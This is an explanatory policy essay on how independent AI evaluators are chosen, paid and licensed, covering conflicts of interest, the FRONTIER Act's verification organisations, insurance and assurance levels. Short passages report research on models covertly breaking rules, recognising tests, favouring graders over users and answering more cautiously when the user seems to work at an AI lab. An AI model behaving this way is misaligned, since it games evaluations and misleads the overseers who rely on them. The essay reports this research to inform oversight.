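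Bak-Coleman's clearest point, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is that AEF-1's checklist can miss recent employment. Evaluators state whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer no. He gives the example of a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* who had recently moved from OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, which the report's checklist didn't mention. In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

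AEF-1's general rule on conflicts is broader than that question, so an evaluator who read it carefully might disclose a recent job anyway. But people tend to answer only what they are asked, and a checklist is supposed to catch what they would otherwise leave out. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could include a question about whether anyone on the team has worked for, consulted for, owned shares in or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor in the past four years. The field is young, so many of the best-qualified people would have to answer yes, but they would only have to disclose the connection.

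Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors' stakes is partly right too. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under assessment but doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. As he acknowledges, it requires evaluators to disclose any stake a competitor holds in them, so Goodfire would have to report Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it. The open letter is stricter and says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The forum could add that rule to AEF-1.

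He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Apollo, for example, received some of its first grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple later moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. That removes most of their personal profit, but Bak-Coleman anticipates this defense and argues that public trust depends on how the whole arrangement looks as well as on intentions.

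A donor's stake in an AI company is probably a weaker influence than a job offer, because most donors don't read drafts or take part in the tests. The stake matters more when an evaluator gets most of its money from one person. Evaluators could publish what share of their budget comes from each large donor and ask those donors about major holdings in AI companies. If a donor refuses to answer, that would also be worth publishing.

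Other parts of the critique are less fair. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1's 19 pages with a one-page policy for medical journals, but AEF-1 also covers who controls the evaluator and other conditions of its work. He calls the evaluations "clearly captured" because of the evaluators' ties, but he hasn't identified a finding that an evaluator softened. Nobody has repeated these evaluations with a team that lacks such ties, so it is unknown whether the ties affected the results.

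### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its research. The report worried people who fear that AI systems will soon build their successors with little human help, and NPR reports that some of them called for new regulation. METR also disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered no to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment.

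Both statements were accurate, and together they illustrate Bak-Coleman's objection and its limits. The checklist alone would not have warned readers, but METR published the information anyway, which allowed him to use it against the standard. Under METR's own conflicts policy, which he quotes, staff should write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them.

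Many reasonable outsiders would trust the report somewhat less. How much less depends on what the evaluator did, when the talks began, and how much Anthropic was offering, particularly if the offer included shares whose price might respond to the report. An evaluator who decided which evidence to believe could have changed the conclusion far more than one who checked the arithmetic in an appendix.

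Readers can't work out the likely direction of the bias either. In the Enron case, a lenient report clearly helped the client. Here, a finding that Claude greatly speeds up AI research may both alarm regulators and attract investors. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic might therefore exaggerate the speed-up or play it down, depending on what they thought Anthropic wanted. Disclosing the talks gives readers reason to be careful, but they still can't know which way to correct the result.

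METR could have given them more help by keeping that person away from the conclusions once the talks began. American heart specialists use a similar rule when they write treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator in talks with Anthropic could similarly explain how its systems work and leave others to decide what the evidence means. METR would lose some expertise at the last stage, but not at the stages where it is most useful.

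### What evaluators would lose without these ties

A complete ban on ties would exclude many people who know where to look for problems. Few people outside the leading developers have trained a very large model or run the systems that monitor one. A former OpenAI employee may know that a certain log is unreliable or that engineers routinely skip a certain check, which an evaluator who has never worked there may not think to ask about. People also move from evaluators to developers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before joining the company.

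Korbak and colleagues argue that safety work depends on close, trusting cooperation between a developer's staff and outside experts. Joint work by Apollo and OpenAI in 2025 supports this view. Apollo built tests for covert misbehaviour, such as a model secretly breaking a rule it had accepted, and OpenAI trained its models to avoid it. In these tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. Apollo couldn't have retrained o3 alone, and OpenAI might not have designed such demanding tests.

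Cooperation hasn't stopped Apollo Research and OpenAI from jointly publishing results that reflect badly on how OpenAI trains its models. Apollo says their later work found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their graders wanted over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

Unlike an inspector, a research partner helps choose the questions and shares credit for the answers, so it has a reason to want the project to succeed. If Apollo examines a training method that it helped OpenAI develop, it will be partly judging its own work. METR or Transluce could assess those methods, and Apollo could concentrate on methods it did not help develop.

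### Whether OpenAI has to act on what they find

Independent findings do little good if the developer ignores them. OpenAI has published one useful record of how it responded to outside advice. Before releasing its free gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo to review its tests of whether someone could retrain the models for harmful purposes. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

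That is a better record than sceptics might expect, especially on the urgent points. But many of the changes were new analyses or clearer explanations in the accompanying paper, which cost much less than delaying a release. OpenAI also tallied its responses itself. A recommendation to stop a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be a harder test of its willingness to act on the assessors' advice.

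The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the authority to delay a release. It will read Transluce's unredacted report, including the results on internal models that Transluce can't publish. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were missing serious deception, the committee could insist on better tests before the next model came out. If the committee did nothing, Transluce could say publicly that restrictions had affected its report, but not what it had found in the internal models.

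## The FRONTIER Act and other plans for licensing and paying AI auditors

OpenAI and its assessors settle access, redactions and payment by private contract. Congress could write some of those terms into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers against a public standard. Each developer would still choose its own IVO.

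### Which developers the bill covers

The bill applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties depend on how much they earned and spent over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
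| Required check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by an IVO |
| What the check is for | Whether the developer follows its own published safety framework | Also whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Minimum frequency of reports | Once a year | Every six months for the IVO |
| Federal licence for the checker | Not needed | Needed for the IVO |

A company needs the checks only if it exceeds both amounts, so a start-up that had spent $5 billion of investors' money on a powerful model but sold nothing would need neither. This gap is odd because the bill treats a model as potentially dangerous even while only its developer is using it.

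A developer that promises little in its framework could pass the yearly audit easily, although the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that the model helps cause an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

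Suppose that a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and that the disaster people fear would cost $500 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of the disaster is below:

$50 billion ÷ $500 billion = 10%

An IVO would approve the developer's safeguards if it put the chance at 8%, but not if it put it at 12%. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within four percentage points. The developer would probably supply the estimate of the benefits.

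### Who chooses and pays the verifier

For the yearly audit, the developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether an auditor could also sell consulting to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

The developer also picks its IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but the developer presumably would. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also predicts that developers would select and pay their verifiers. The bill's ban on payments that depend on the result applies only to yearly audits. For IVOs, a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

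Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of this requirement could exclude any organisation that gets most of its income from a few developers, as an IVO paid by its clients probably would. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much financial dependence to allow.

The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection is reasonable because few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But it also means that the risk of being sued would do little to offset an IVO's fear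 of losing a client.

The main risk for a lenient IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a developer the IVO approved turns out to have had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. An IVO with four clients would lose much more business by losing its licence than by offending one client. But an IVO with a single client would lose the same business either way, and the client may well act faster than the government. The rule could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending dozens of precautions, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

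### What the government and the public would see

The bill is stronger on reporting. An IVO must send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't read it first and negotiate changes. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion but need not include the developer's own answer. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

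Very large developers would have to give IVOs access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and an IVO would report any important limits on its access. OpenAI's current assessors have to negotiate for each of these. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. But these checks would be optional, and they would do little to deter an IVO that never expects one.

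The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must publish both within 30 days and explain what kinds of material it removed and why. It may remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things. That phrase could cover an account of a safeguard that doesn't work, which is what an outside researcher would most want to read. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. The bill doesn't give IVOs that right, and it exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests.

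*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The point about records is a good one, because the bill lets an IVO see a developer's existing records and requires both to keep material supporting the assessments, but doesn't list what the developer has to record during training. The Commerce Department had this problem after its email breach, when Microsoft couldn't provide logs it had never collected.

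The government could at least act on what it learned. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Gujarat's pollution regulator had a comparable power to cut off a factory's electricity.

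The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists no later step. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't seem to have moved since, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

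A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A single set of rules would be simpler for developers, but if the federal rules on IVOs turned out to be weak, no state could require stricter checks.

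### State laws, Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Connecticut has gone furthest in practice. AI Frontiers reports that a law the state enacted in spring 2026 allows its consumer-protection department to approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further by shielding developers from tort liability (lawsuits for harm they caused) if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Such a shield makes a certificate worth much more to the developer. If a company expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, it could pay a verifier $10 million for approval and still save a lot of money. It would also have less financial reason to prevent the harm. Connecticut's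 partial protection creates a weaker version of the same temptation.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can order a model blocked, and the developer can challenge the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

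On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The developer monitors its models, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees all three. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

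| Plan | Who approves the verifier | What the check can lead to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | Fines for developers that break the rules, and an emergency order if risk is imminent | In House committees |
| Connecticut's pilot | State consumer-protection department | Some help in court for certified companies | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 | State attorney general | A shield from lawsuits for certified developers | Failed |
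| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | The government can ask a court to block a model | Under revision |
| White House accord | Nobody | The board committee should make sure the company fixes problems | Signed, but voluntary |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. People in the audit business wrote both commentaries, and rules that favour established firms would bring those firms more work. But the accord does leave a gap, since a developer could satisfy its terms by asking an evaluator to test one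 minor safeguard for a week.

### Hadfield's case for a market in regulation

The idea behind IVOs owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. She calls it a regulatory market, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and requires AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

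The argument assumes that legislators and officials will write poor technical rules because they understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it. This is often true, but governments can hire experts too. Britain's AI Security Institute designs its own tests of leading models and publishes software that other evaluators use.

Technology also changes faster than legislation. A test that a law required in 2024 might now be one that every model passes or recognises. Hadfield proposes that the government specify results rather than methods, so that an IVO could replace an outdated test within a week without waiting for Congress. This argument is probably the strongest part of the case, and the FRONTIER Act follows it by letting each IVO propose its own methods and requiring it to keep them up to date.

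Specifying results helps only if someone can observe them. A regulator can check whether rivers are cleaner by sampling the water, but a government that wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe may see nothing unusual for years, whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in twenty. It would have to rely on tests and on the IVOs' judgement, and the models' behaviour makes even that difficult. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce in which models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

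Competition is supposed to give private regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods. An IVO that could assess a model thoroughly in two weeks would win clients from one that took two months. But developers choose the IVO, and they may value speed and a favourable result more than thoroughness.

So the argument depends on the government noticing lax regulators and revoking their licences. But it starts from the premise that officials know too little to regulate AI, and they may also know too little to judge the private regulators. Hadfield's defenders can reply that judging a test is often easier than inventing one. Officials could compare several IVOs' reports on similar models, order repeat assessments, or test IVOs on a model with a hidden fault. These checks need some skilled staff, but fewer than direct regulation would.

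In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a mathematical model to study how governments could reward private regulators. They warned against paying regulators only for the unsafe behaviour they catch, because companies would adjust to how closely the regulators were looking, and regulators would then have less reason to improve their methods. They recommended rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule is close to this, as long as the Under Secretary can find out what an IVO missed.

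### Choosing the most optimistic verifier

AI Frontiers objects that verifiers will have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. Letting developers choose would favor lenient verifiers even if every verifier were honest. In the earlier example, a developer's safeguards were acceptable if the chance of a disaster was below 10%. Suppose that four IVOs study the same developer and honestly put the chance at 6%, 9%, 13% and 16%. Their average is 11%, so the safeguards should fail. But a developer that knows roughly how each IVO thinks will hire the one that says 6% and pass.

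If an official assigned one of the four IVOs at random, the developer would have an even chance of failing. If developers chose their own, the two stricter IVOs would get no clients and would eventually close or relax their methods. The government would then see verifiers who mostly agree that the developers are safe. Credit rating agencies similarly relaxed their methods when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

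A developer might still want a strict IVO to help its reputation. This incentive would work best if outsiders could tell which IVOs were strict, but the public would see only redacted reports. In Gujarat, the head of the regulator knew which auditors were honest, and most factories still hired the others.

There is no evidence yet from working IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are from the industry. These reports would help Congress notice a problem, but by then developers and IVOs would have built their businesses around the existing rules and would probably resist changing them.

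### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes a law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay if a developer's model caused harm for which the developer was liable, so it would want to know how dangerous the model was before setting a price. If its inspectors were too lenient, the insurer would lose its own money.

This could work well for ordinary harm. Suppose a developer's AI agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a $200 million data leak. The insurer should expect to pay:

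0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

If better monitoring halved the chance, it would save the insurer $10 million a year. The insurer could spend $2 million on inspections, offer the developer a $5 million discount for installing the monitoring, and still gain $3 million. The insurer also has a reason to check that the monitoring works, whereas an IVO earns the same fee whether or not it does.

Rare catastrophes are harder because insurance policies have limits. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion, and the policy covers the first $1 billion. The expected losses are:

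Society: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

Insurer: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

Halving the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't pay $5 million for an inspection that did so. A higher coverage limit would strengthen the incentive, but no insurer can promise more than it can pay. AI claims could also arrive together, because thousands of businesses may be using the same faulty model on the same day.

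Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are very few for AI catastrophes. Imagine five developers operating for ten years, or 50 developer-years in all. The chance of seeing no disaster would be:

If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

If the yearly risk is 1 in 100: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A decade without a disaster would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk were ten times what the insurer had assumed. Competition could make this worse, because a cautious insurer that charged for the higher risk would lose clients to an optimistic one, much as the stricter IVOs lost theirs. The optimistic insurer could look right for many years.

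Insurers can cover an industry that has had few accidents, as they do with nuclear power. American law requires the owner of a large nuclear plant to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the plants contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. But nuclear plants also have a government regulator with its own inspectors, so their record doesn't show what insurance would achieve alone.

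Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm, and a law can't make them sell policies at a price developers will accept. The government might have to cover the largest losses, which would again give insurers less reason to prevent them. Insurance could also make good testing methods harder to obtain. An insurer that discovered which tests predict expensive failures could use them to pick the safest clients, and would lose that advantage if it published its findings. Regulators could require insurers to share data on claims and near misses, as long as the rules protected customers' secrets.

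### Levels of assurance

Under any of these payment schemes, someone who hears that an auditor has examined a developer still doesn't know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to address this problem. The levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusions, not how safe the developer is.

A level-one audit examines particular AI systems for a limited time and depends heavily on what the developer provides. At levels two and three, auditors see more confidential information, examine more of how the company works, and rely less on the developer's word. At level four, the auditor monitors the developer continuously and could detect a serious attempt at deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't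 think auditors are technically ready for the highest levels.

A stated level would address Desai's complaint about the White House accord. If one developer announced a successful audit at level one and another at level three, customers would know that the second result was better supported. But levels can also mislead, because a developer can advertise a high level without mentioning what the auditor found. The public summary therefore needs to give the level, the systems and risks covered, the main conclusions and the important gaps. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to communicate results clearly to outsiders while keeping sensitive details confidential.

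To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods and exploring alternatives to payment by the client. Standard terms could make it harder for a developer to offer the work to whichever auditor accepts the narrowest scope, but the developer could still choose the auditor it expected to be most lenient. Assurance levels make a weak audit easier to recognise, but a different payment scheme would be needed to make auditors less afraid of losing the client.

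### Four ways to pay for an audit

The table compares the main options. In the second design, a levy (a compulsory charge) goes into a common fund, and a public body uses that fund to pay the auditors it assigns.

| Who pays | Auditor's incentive | Expertise | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep the client, unless someone is likely to detect leniency | Can attract specialists and keep a team that knows the developer's systems | Falls on the developer | Auditors were often inaccurate in Gujarat; US financial audits seem to have improved under public inspection |
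| Pooled levy, with assigned auditors | Satisfy the body that assigns the work | Few qualified teams are available, and reassignment loses knowledge | Falls on developers, with extra administration | False passes fell by about 80% in Gujarat, but several reforms started together |
| Government | Satisfy officials, whose priorities may change | Can get privileged access, but has to compete with AI companies for staff | Falls on taxpayers unless developers pay fees | Public bodies do much of the checking in risky industries, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well |
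| Insurer | Prevent claims, up to the policy's limit | Would have to hire evaluators or train its own | Falls on developers through their premiums | Nuclear insurance exists, but nobody has tested whether insurers can prevent AI catastrophes |

The choice between these plans is unlikely to depend on cost. A developer that barely qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. An assessment costing $20 million a year, a hypothetical but generous figure, would add about 0.6% to that spending. The same amount could be too much for a small company, which is a reason to limit the most demanding checks to the largest developers.

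Skilled auditors are in shorter supply than funding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A public body with only two such teams couldn't assign them unpredictably, whoever paid. Chiodo also warned that auditors who work beside a developer's staff and go to their Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. A levy wouldn't prevent that, but rotating individual auditors every year or two might.

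Congress could combine these designs. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a fee that covers the cost of a public register. A similar fee could go into a fund for IVOs, and the Under Secretary could choose each developer's IVO from those with the right skills and no recent ties to it. Developers could no longer dismiss an IVO for criticizing them, and IVOs could stay for three or four years and learn how a developer works. The Under Secretary could also have a second IVO repeat part of the work without warning. Developers could carry insurance for ordinary harms such as data leaks, where claims are common enough for insurers to set a price.

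This combination would depend heavily on one official. An Under Secretary could help the industry by assigning every developer the most lenient IVO, or punish a particular company by assigning it the harshest. Assigning qualified IVOs by lottery would reduce both risks and let researchers compare the IVOs' findings, as they did with Gujarat's auditors.
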